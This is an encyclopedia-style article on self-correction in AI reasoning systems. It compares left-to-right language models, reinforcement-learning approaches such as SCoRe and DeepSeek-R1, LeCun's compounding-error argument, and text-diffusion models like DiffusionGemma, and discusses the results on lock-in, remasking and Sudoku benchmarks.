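# Self-correction in AI reasoning systems beyond left-to-right text models

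## What it means for a reasoning model to correct itself

In AI research, self-correction means that a reasoning system finds and repairs an error in its own work before giving a final answer. A reasoning system is any program that works towards an answer through intermediate steps, whether the problem is an exam question, a piece of software or a maze. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and reason in writing. They write from left to right and cannot change what they have already written, so a model that notices a mistake can only add a correction after it. Other kinds of system, most of them still small or experimental, can change the earlier work itself. Researchers disagree about how useful this ability is, partly because they use "self-correction" to mean different things.

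### The four operations

To correct an error, a system has to detect that something is wrong, locate where it went wrong, change the work there, and decide when to stop. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for language models that keeps these operations separate. The model first writes its solution as a series of separate steps, then judges whether the final answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step. A program around the model deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the last good step. The loop ends when the model judges the answer right, when it can find no faulty step, or after a set number of rounds.

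A model can be good at one of these operations and poor at the next. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three language models 500 of the harder problems from a standard set of school arithmetic questions and collected their wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and repaired 29%. These models were already old when Li published, and the third, from DeepSeek, made only 30 errors, so the percentages don't indicate how well current systems correct themselves. But they show that the share of errors a model recognises can be a poor predictor of the share it repairs.

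A model can repair more errors than it notices. Li asked models to find errors and to correct them in separate requests, and a model asked to check and correct its answer could solve the problem again from scratch and get it right without noticing the original error. This repairs the answer, but it is doubtful whether it counts as self-correction.

### Resampling, outside help and retraining

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same question can produce a different answer. If a model gets a certain problem right six times in ten, rerunning it after a wrong answer will give the right answer six times in ten, even though the model has not found an error. Samanta and colleagues argue that reported gains from self-correction often come from rerunning the model in this way. Li's results are consistent with this. Given up to three rounds of checking and re-solving,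 Claude 3 Haiku reached the right answer on 61% of the problems it had first got wrong, though it had recognised only one in ten of its wrong solutions to those problems. The line between rerunning and correcting is not perfectly clear, since the method of Samanta and colleagues also draws its new continuation at random. Their method counts as correction because the model chooses where to start again.

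Outside help is easier to recognise. A tool such as a calculator or a program that runs the model's code can show that a result is wrong. Feedback can also come from a second model trained to find errors, a reward model that scores each answer, or several copies of a model that debate one another. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) counts all of these as extrinsic feedback. A separate check on an answer is called a verifier, and a good one can be very effective. But *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement with outside feedback does not show that the model could have recognised its mistake alone. Critics have also objected that some early reports of success used the correct answers to decide when the model should revise.

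Researchers call self-correction without outside help intrinsic. Samanta and colleagues tested their method both with an oracle, a checker that already has the right answer, and with only the model's own assessment of its answers.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter language model edit its own weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This made the model 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Such an edit changes the model's future answers but does not correct any answer it is working on.

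### How a left-to-right model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. To produce the next token, the model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that holds its working, and from that list computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on a text that is now one token longer. In symbols, the probability of a text $x$ made of $n$ tokens is

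$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

that is, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given only the tokens before it. The technical term for such a model is autoregressive. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, compare it to a typewriter.

A left-to-right text model can only add tokens at the end and cannot change those it has already written. A wrong token therefore stays in the text and becomes part of the input to every later prediction. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives this as the reason language models run a high risk of failure on hard problems with exact answers, where one incorrect token can make the whole answer wrong.

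The usual remedy is a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A model that makes a mistake partway through can write "wait", try again, and still finish with the right answer. This is genuine self-correction by the definition above, because the model repairs the mistake before its answer is final. But the mistake stays in the text, and the model has to continue with it there unless a program outside the model cuts the text back, as in the method of Samanta and colleagues.

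### Three designs that can change earlier work

A text-diffusion model starts from a block of blanks or random tokens, called the canvas, and refines the whole block over several steps. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an experimental model, DiffusionGemma, whose canvas holds 256 tokens. The model can revise any of these tokens in light of all the others until it finishes the canvas and moves on to the next. After that, it can't change the finished canvas. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that in older designs that start from blanks, a word that has replaced a blank stays put unless the designer adds remasking, which turns a doubtful token back into a blank so that the model predicts it again.

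Google DeepMind gave the problem $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$ to DiffusionGemma and to Gemma 4, the left-to-right model from which it was made, and told both to state the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, arrived at −25 and appended a correction. DiffusionGemma also initially favoured −1, but changed its answer to −15 and then −25 as the reasoning formed later in the canvas. It finished in five steps, with the correct answer at the start of its response. The test strongly disadvantages a left-to-right model, because Google DeepMind had switched off the chain of thought and the prompt demanded an answer before any working. The example illustrates the mechanism well but is little evidence of which model reasons better, and Gemma 4 scores higher on nearly all of the company's own benchmarks.

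A looped model applies the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's model, the state has two parts, a current answer and a kind of scratchpad. Each round updates the scratchpad several times and then the answer. Any part of the answer can change until the last round.

An energy-based model learns to give each candidate answer or hidden state a single score, called the energy, which is lower when the candidate fits the problem better. To improve a candidate, the system finds the small change that would lower the energy fastest, makes it, and repeats. The categories can overlap. For example, *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped model in which every pass lowers the energy.

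All these systems need a rule for stopping. DiffusionGemma stops refining a canvas when its predictions are confident and two steps in a row agree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the looped model in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* to estimate whether its answer was already right. Chen and colleagues stop when the energy is almost flat. They acknowledge that a system that stops when it settles can still give a wrong answer, because it can reach a fixed point, a state that further steps no longer change, where the answer is wrong. Lock-in occurs when a system commits early to a wrong answer and later steps fail to undo it. It can affect looped and energy-based models as well as left-to-right ones.

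The phrase "beyond text" can mean that a model writes text in an order other than left to right, that it reasons in numbers and puts nothing into words until the end, or that its output is not text, such as an image or a robot's movements. Text-diffusion models are beyond text only in the first sense. They still produce text, and DiffusionGemma can write a chain of thought like any other language model. Looped and energy-based puzzle solvers reason in numbers and output a completed grid or a path through a maze. Diffusion is also a familiar way to make images, in which the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Google notes that text is harder because a pixel's value can change slightly, while a token can only be replaced with a different one.

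### Sudoku as the running example

Much of the evidence about these designs comes from Sudoku, a puzzle on a nine-by-nine grid divided into nine three-by-three boxes. Some of the 81 cells already contain digits, and the solver must fill in the others so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has a single solution.

Sudoku is useful for studying self-correction because one wrong digit leads to others. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 other cells. If a solver writes a 7 where a 4 belongs, none of those 20 cells can take a 7, including the ones where a 7 belongs. The solver then fills those with wrong digits too, each of which restricts 20 cells in turn. The contradiction may not appear until much of the grid is full, and by then the cell that looks wrong is seldom the one with the original error. Logical Intelligence's *What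 Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) bases its case against left-to-right models mainly on this problem, because they commit to each token as they write it and cannot easily revise a digit when a conflict appears later. The company sells an energy-based model, and its argument gives little attention to what a left-to-right model can work out in a chain of thought before it writes the grid.

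The standard test is Sudoku-Extreme, which Wang and colleagues assembled from existing collections, including some puzzles that enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty by how many times a good conventional solving program has to guess and backtrack. The average was 22 per puzzle, against 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. A model trains on 1,000 puzzles and is tested on 422,786 others, and an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. Swapping digits throughout a grid, or rearranging its rows and columns in permitted ways, gives a new valid puzzle. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the usual practice of making 1,000 variants of each training puzzle, for about a million in all.

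Scores have risen fast. In 2025, the looped model of Wang and colleagues solved 55% of the test puzzles and Jolicoeur-Martineau's solved 87%. In November 2026, the system of Chen and colleagues reached 99.9% when it made five attempts at each puzzle and kept the one with the lowest energy. DiffusionGemma can rewrite any position on its canvas, yet it solved none of the Sudokus that Google DeepMind gave it from a different public collection. After the company trained it further on such puzzles, it solved 84.4%. Evidently a model must learn which digits are wrong as well as be able to change them.

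### Five positions and four questions

Researchers and companies in this field hold five positions on how a machine should correct itself. The first is that left-to-right models can do so well enough by writing more, provided they learn to check what they have written. Advocates of text diffusion think a model should be able to rewrite any word. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag list self-correction among DiffusionGemma's attractions, but they recommend ordinary Gemma 4 to anyone who needs the best quality. Builders of looped models think correction should happen in the hidden state, and Wang and colleagues call chain of thought "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". Supporters of energy-based models want a model to score whole answers and improve the score, and Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* argues that reliance on discrete tokens fundamentally limits language models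 as reasoners. The fifth position is that any model needs an outside check, such as a proof checker or software tests, to correct itself reliably.

These approaches can be combined. Chen and colleagues combine looping with energy-based methods, DiffusionGemma generates its canvases from left to right, and a verifier can be added to any system. The positions differ on four factual questions.

The most basic question is whether a model can detect its own wrong answers without outside help. If it cannot, being able to rewrite them is of little use, and the case for outside checks is strong. A second question is how to measure correction. A model that revises its answers will spoil some right ones as well as repair some wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of each. A third is whether success at puzzles carries over to other work. Sudoku has fixed rules and one right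 answer, while most real tasks have neither, and Chen and colleagues say they have tested their method only on structured problems of this sort. The last question is whether people can follow a correction that the model never writes down. A looped model corrects itself by overwriting a list of numbers, so its mistake doesn't remain in readable text as a left-to-right model's does.

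## The view that text models can correct themselves by writing more

A left-to-right text model cannot erase a mistake, but it may not need to. If it writes an objection to a wrong step and then a better step, the tokens that follow can build on the better one.

Silver, Sun and colleagues give an example in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, was working out the weekly pay of a woman who earns $10 an hour, and 1.2 times that for overtime. The researchers changed the multiplier in its partial solution to 1.5, which made the overtime rate $15. The model then wrote that the problem gave 1.2, recalculated the rate as $12 and continued. The incorrect $15 stayed in the text but did not affect the rest of the solution.

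If text models can reliably correct themselves by writing more, developers can get self-correction from training alone and have little reason to replace a design that already works well. The case for keeping that design therefore depends on whether training can teach models to correct themselves this way and how often they succeed.

### Training on mistakes and their fixes

People who notice an error while writing usually delete it, so published text contains few mistakes followed immediately by corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether supplying such passages would help. They generated school-style arithmetic problems with a program so that they could insert errors and be certain the corrections were right. A typical error was to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on.

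They put these false starts and fixes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The resulting models were more accurate than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. Within a reasonable range, adding more errors improved accuracy, even when about half of the solution steps had an error inserted. The models still wrote mostly correct steps and corrected their rare errors.

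When Ye and colleagues pretrained a model on clean solutions and added the mistakes only later, in a light round of training that adjusted few of its weights, accuracy hardly improved. Retraining all the weights on enough data with mistakes did improve accuracy. A very light round was enough to teach a model to detect its errors, which suggests that correcting them is a separate and harder skill.

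Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, had less success with existing models. They trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on worked multiplications and four-by-four Sudokus. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. This training barely improved multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

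The researchers then compared planted errors with natural ones, which the same base model had made after training only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, the model built from Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. A model may miss natural errors because it makes them where it assigns a high probability to the wrong step, and it still does when it reads the step back. This seems more likely than the explanation that natural errors are unfamiliar to the model. In multiplication, where Wu and colleagues checked, their method of planting errors could reproduce more than 95% of the natural errors exactly, and two of the three models still missed most natural errors.

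### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model is trained on its own mistakes. It attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

Google DeepMind's SCoRe was an early success in training models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, told it there might be an error, and asked it to answer again. Before the training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

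Training the model to imitate successful revisions didn't solve this. It either learned to fix old mistakes and not the ones it now made, or it learned to change almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning also ended in the second habit, since a model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They first rewarded good second attempts while holding the first attempts close to those of the original model. They then rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second,

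$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, ideally above 1. A repair earns $\alpha$, a spoiled answer costs $\alpha$, and a revision that leaves the result as it was earns nothing extra.

After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% at the first attempt to 64.4% at the second. Revision now corrected wrong answers on 5.8% of the problems and made right answers wrong on 1.4%. Most of the improvement over the original model thus came from keeping right answers unchanged. The team trained for only one round of revision, but *Learning to Self-Correct through Chain-of-Thought Verification* describes a model that learned to correct itself once and could then keep revising in a loop. That model worked on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions.

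The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the separate request to revise. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model called R1-Zero writes its reasoning and then its answer, and earns reward only for a correct final answer and for putting the two parts in the required format. For each question the model produces 16 responses, and training compares them with one another. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

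$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})},$$

which is positive if the response did better than the average of its group. Training makes everything in a positive-scoring response more likely, including any rechecking along the way.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew much longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded rechecking, so rechecking presumably spread because responses that included it reached the right answer more often.

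A result from SCoRe seems to conflict with this. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only single attempts, the model's score fell from 61.8% to 59.4% after it revised its answers. But they measured whether a model can improve a finished answer on request. R1-Zero revises before it answers, in a chain of thought that could run to 65,536 tokens late in training.

### Planting errors in a model's reasoning

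A model can score high just by making few mistakes, so Silver and colleagues directly measured how often models recover from one. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, then planted an error by moving a decimal point, swapping an operation or altering a key phrase. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, and LLaMA 3.1 405B, which had the correct solution, graded the result. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with and without a planted error, for a standard set of school arithmetic problems and a harder set from competitions.

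| Model | School, no error planted | School, error planted | Competition, no error planted | Competition, error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
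| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, lost seven points on the school problems. Qwen 2.5 72B, which was almost as accurate without interference, lost 53 points. Only R1 and QwQ had been marketed as reasoning models, yet the larger models among the others recovered fairly often. Silver and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability that good language models already have.

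QwQ's score on the school problems fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when the altered opening came from another model, apparently because the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual self-questioning. R1 still scored 87.0%.

These figures probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be unusually easy to spot, and the gap that Wu and colleagues found between planted and natural errors shows how much this can matter.

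Newer reasoning models do even better on planted errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine freely downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each chain of thought at one of five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through, and made one of seven changes. These included misleading content, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a recovery if at least five reached the right answer.

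Most models recovered almost every time, and the smallest did worst. The two strongest recovered more than 99% of the time after as many as five wrong steps, with some reasoning of their own between each. But the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so the results are little evidence of how well models recover on problems they can barely solve. Interruptions did less harm the later they came, perhaps because by then the reasoning often contained most of the solution.

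Recovery also takes extra tokens. A planted wrong step lengthened the rest of the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote almost five times as much, though it did the same after a harmless insertion. In every model, an inserted paragraph of Wikipedia lengthened the reasoning more than a wrong step did, by 53% to 665%.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) covers 13 models of widely varying size. The larger models coped much better with mathematical errors in a chain of thought, but only slightly better with skipped steps. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues tested models on rambling, irrelevant, misleading and incorrect thoughts. Von Recum and colleagues report that this study found that reasoning models struggle to recover when their chain of thought starts with a misleading passage.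 They consider its set-up less realistic than their own because the misleading passage didn't come from the model's own reasoning.

Direct evidence on the strongest commercial models is scarce, because many of their makers don't let outsiders edit a half-written response. Researchers can instead show a model faulty reasoning and ask for the first wrong step. On logical deduction problems, von Recum and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, found that step 83% of the time, compared with 41% for the older GPT-4. However, o3 had not written the faulty reasoning itself. Samanta and colleagues found that models located their own errors reliably when they had written their reasoning as separate steps, but not when they had written an ordinary chain of thought. This limits the case for writing more, though the remedy is to prompt the model differently, which requires no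 new architecture.

### LeCun's compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that the left-to-right design itself is at fault. A wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he set out his argument. The acceptable answers to a question form a tree that branches at each token. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token leaves this tree. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

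$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If one token in a hundred goes wrong and the answer is 500 tokens long, this gives $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, or about 0.7%. Making the model ten times more reliable raises the figure to 61%, but lengthening the answer to 5,000 tokens lowers it to 0.7% again. LeCun accepts that training can reduce $e$, but holds that it cannot remove the problem and that a solution requires models that do not generate text this way.

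The formula assumes that errors are permanent, and they might be if they lead a model into unfamiliar text. In *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum debate about the argument, a commenter called Razied gives the example of a model that analyses a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books seldom contain such mistakes, so the model has to continue a kind of text it has never seen, and it treats the false statement as true. Each further error takes it further from the text it was trained on. Razied thought that fixing this would require a huge collection of models' mistakes with corrections, and that nobody would ever assemble one.

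Reinforcement learning has since provided something close to it. Based on the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero produced about five million responses during training, including mistaken ones, and learned from the score of each. Another participant in the debate answered LeCun more bluntly, arguing that models often write a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as a text gets longer.

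R1-Zero's results also support this view. If its reasoning on a competition problem ran to 5,000 tokens and any error made the final answer wrong, a success rate of 77.9% would require fewer than one error per 20,000 tokens. It is more plausible that the model made errors and corrected them.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model in which errors are recoverable. The reasoning is either on track or off track at each step. Suppose that it goes off track with probability $e$ when it is on track, and returns with probability $r$ when it is off. If $p_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

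$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t).$$

The first term covers reasoning that was on track and stayed there, and the second covers reasoning that was off track and returned. In the long run the probability stops changing, so $p_{t+1} = p_t = p$. Substituting gives $e\,p = r\,(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, this is $0.2/0.21$, or about 95%. For reasoning that starts on track, the probability after $n$ steps is

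$$p_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With these numbers, it settles at 95% within about 20 steps and stays there, whether the text runs to 500 steps or 50,000. If $r$ is zero, the equation is the same as LeCun's.

Both calculations assume that the rates are constant and that what happens next depends only on whether the reasoning is currently on track. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called this kind of independence a strong assumption. LeCun's calculation also assumes that no error is repaired. The reply assumes that every error can be repaired, that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one, and that a repair undoes all the damage.

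LeCun's formula gives the chance that every token is right, while the reply is about the chance that the reasoning is sound when the model answers. For a mathematics problem with a short answer, the second chance matters because the working isn't graded. But a long program or proof must be free of errors throughout, so the model has to write out a clean copy, and it can make mistakes in that copy too.

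The value of $r$ in real systems is uncertain. If $r$ is 0.2, an error lasts five steps on average. This roughly matches von Recum and colleagues' finding that expressions of doubt surge after an interruption and return to normal within about five sentences, but that finding concerns planted errors. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that $r$ is much lower for natural errors, at least in small models. If $r$ is no higher than $e$, long-run accuracy is 50% or less.

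Errors that a model can never notice are worse. Suppose that $e$ is still 0.01 and $r$ still 0.2, but a tenth of the errors are permanent because the model never notices them. The chance of being on track after 500 steps falls from 95% to about 59%, and after 5,000 steps it is below 1%. The decline is exponential again, as LeCun argued, but ten times slower. Ordinary models can fail to notice their own mistakes, so this possibility can't be dismissed, and LeCun's argument is best read as a warning about the share of errors that are permanent.

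LeCun also objects, independently of the formula, that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 2024 interview). Reasoning models partly get around this by writing more tokens when they run into trouble, as their longer responses after planted errors show. LeCun would still call this wasteful, since he wants a system to improve its answer internally before putting anything into words.

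### When "wait" is only a manner of speaking

Much of the evidence that models correct themselves is that they write phrases such as "wait, let me recheck". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that a model is reconsidering. But a model can learn to write these phrases without reconsidering anything. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, when models wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" but failed to fix the mistake, they almost always repeated the same wrong step.

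In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) compares models' self-corrections to epanorthosis, the classical name for correcting oneself in mid-speech. The Roman teacher Quintilian observed that feigned second thoughts make a speaker seem less calculating. A model's self-corrections may reassure a reader in the same way, whether or not the model has rechecked anything. Boggia argues that the words can still have an effect because, once in the text, they make alternative lines of reasoning more probable. He adds that such correction is dependable only when it is based on something concrete, such as a tool result, and cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside help.

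Experiments by Von Recum and colleagues support the claim that the words have an effect. They had another model rewrite a model's partial reasoning in a more assertive style while keeping the content the same. Afterward, 8% of the sentences the model wrote expressed doubt, compared with 15% in undisturbed reasoning, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. When the rewriting came early, most models also wrote far less. The shorter reasoning may explain some of the lost accuracy, but since the content was the same, the phrasing evidently affected how carefully the models continued.

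They also tried adding "Wait" straight after an interruption on a set of logic problems. When they had replaced an early step with the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, adding the word raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. After a wrong step, it raised the rate by less than one point, though the models already recovered from most wrong steps without it. The word seems to help much more when the reasoning has gone off topic than when it contains a mistake. Models also write "Wait" when nothing is wrong. One of them did so after being given a correct step from another model, then checked the step and found it correct.

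## The view that a model should be able to rewrite any word: text diffusion

When a left-to-right model writes "wait" and tries again, its mistake stays in the text. Advocates of text diffusion want the model to replace the wrong words instead, so that reasoning near the end of a passage can still change an answer at the beginning. Some text-diffusion models can do this by design, while others need an extra rule that lets them change words they have already filled in. Both kinds face the harder problem of changing only the wrong words.

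### How DiffusionGemma refines a canvas

To train DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind took blocks of 256 tokens from its training text and replaced some of them with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. It replaced very few tokens in some blocks and nearly all in others. The model had to predict the original token at every position. Nothing marked the replacements, so the model learned that any token in the block might be wrong. Researchers call this uniform noise, because every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to appear as a replacement.

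To write a passage, the model starts from a canvas of 256 random tokens and goes through these steps up to 48 times:

1. The model reads the prompt and the whole canvas. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, using the text on both sides.
2. If the predictions are confident and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous round, the process stops and those tokens become the text.
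3. Otherwise the sampler, the program that turns probabilities into text, draws a candidate token for each position.
4. The sampler keeps the candidates at the positions where the model is most certain.
5. It puts a new random token at every other position.

The sampler measures certainty by entropy. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ at some position, the entropy there is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v).$$

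Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, a 99% to 1% split gives about 0.056, and a 99.9% to 0.1% split gives about 0.008.

The sampler sorts the positions from lowest entropy to highest and keeps the first $k$ of them, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$H_1 + H_2 + \cdots + H_{k-1} \le 0.1.$$

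The 0.1 limit applies to the whole canvas, not to each token. If the model gave one token a 99% probability at every position and a single alternative the other 1%, the sampler would keep only two tokens. At 99.9%, it would keep 13. The last token kept doesn't count toward the limit, so the sampler always keeps at least one.

The sampler needs the budget because it draws each candidate separately. If "dark cloud" and "red sunset" both fit, separate draws can produce "dark sunset". This rarely happens where the model gives one word at each position a probability close to 1.

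The sampler also sharpens the probabilities before it draws, more strongly with each step. A 60–40 split between two tokens becomes about 62–38 at the first step and would become about 73–27 near the 48th. Most canvases finish before then. The predictions count as confident once their average entropy is at most 0.005, and the process stops after about 12 steps on average. School arithmetic takes about 9 steps and competitive programming about 17.

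When the sampler randomises a doubtful position, the model still receives its own probabilities from the previous step, blended into a list of numbers for each position, so a half-formed guess can survive. The model also predicts every position again at each step, including those where the sampler kept the token. If the surrounding text has changed enough to make a kept token doubtful, the entropy at that position rises and the sampler may discard the token. The sampler chooses which tokens to keep based only on how unsure the model is, so it doesn't catch mistakes that the model is confident about.

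### Two answers that changed during refinement

These steps explain how DiffusionGemma's answer to the arithmetic problem could change from −1 to −15 and then to −25. At first the canvas held none of the working ($\sqrt{121} = 11$, $11 - 3 = 8$, $7 \times 8 = 56$ and $56 - 81 = -25$). As these lines took shape further along the canvas, the model used them to predict the answer again.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) followed a similar change in more detail. They asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, again with the answer before the reasoning. At step 3 the model's predictions were split between a draft with a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and a draft with a one-digit answer. The extra digit put the words after the answer one place later in the first draft. By step 4 the predictions had settled on one digit,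 most likely 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps the model worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 (20 and about 28.3) and changed the answer to 8 with high confidence.

Eight is correct if "between" excludes the endpoints, since the squares run from $21^2 = 441$ to $28^2 = 784$. If 400 counts, the answer is 9, so the model's earlier answer was arguably defensible, though Engels and colleagues treat it as a mistake. Either way, text later in the canvas changed an answer that came before it. Both examples are single cases that suit the design well, and Engels and colleagues list the frequency of such behaviour as an open question.

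### Lock-in and finished canvases

Lock-in can affect DiffusionGemma too. Engels and colleagues saw the model settle on an early answer, along with the words around it, before the reasoning was complete. This was common when the right answer differed in token length from the wrong one, because correcting it would have meant shifting every later word along the canvas. But it also happened when no shift was needed. The researchers suggest that the model may be able to correct an answer only while its confidence in that answer is still low.

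That would fit how the sampler works. Once the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the sampler keeps that answer on the canvas, and the model's next predictions depend on it. The surrounding words change to fit the answer, which then makes it more probable. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) describes the same problem in blank-based models, in which two wrong tokens can support each other until the text settles at an incorrect fixed point.

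An early token can help the model at first but become an error if it stays. In another test, Engels and colleagues gave DiffusionGemma a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When the model succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". In other runs, "Gold" never rose above the model's second or third choice, and the 3 stayed. The researchers tentatively attribute this to lock-in as well.

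DiffusionGemma can't reopen a finished canvas because it processes each one only once, stores the result, and uses it while writing the next. This avoids reprocessing the whole text every time it grows, which would be slow for long chains of thought. But it limits revision to a small part of a long response. Across seven of Google DeepMind's tests, responses with a chain of thought averaged about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 16 canvases. If the model detects a mistake in the second canvas while writing the fifth, it has to write a correction, just as a left-to-right model does.

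### Why a filled blank normally stays

Developers train a model that starts from blanks by hiding some of the tokens in a text and having the model predict them. To write, the model takes a row of blanks, fills in those it is most confident about, and repeats until none are left.

In *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion*, Meshchaninov, Shibaev and colleagues (2026) argue that filled blanks are permanent because of the mathematics of the training process, in which noise can turn a token into a blank but never into a different token. When the process runs in reverse, a visible token must therefore be the original, so the model copies it unchanged into every later step.

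During training, the visible tokens in a masked diffusion model's input are always correct, but when the model generates text, some may be wrong. It fills several blanks at once, choosing each token without taking into account its choices for the others, so the tokens can clash. A wrong token then stays in place and distorts the model's predictions for the remaining blanks.

The training also leaves the model poorly prepared to detect the problem. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models (2025)* points out that the model is scored only on hidden tokens during training, so it gets no direct information about whether a visible token is wrong. Its confidence in a visible token may therefore be a poor guide to whether that token is right.

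### Random remasking, replacement and targeted remasking

The simplest remedy is to turn some filled tokens back into blanks at random. ReMDM, a method from 2025, does this at each step, and the model then predicts those tokens again. This needs no error signal, but most of the tokens it reopens were already right. If 5 tokens in 100 are wrong and every token has a 5% chance of becoming a blank, one step reopens an average of 4.75 right tokens and 0.25 wrong ones. Meshchaninov and colleagues make this objection and add that remasking does little good early on, when there is too little text to guide a better choice.

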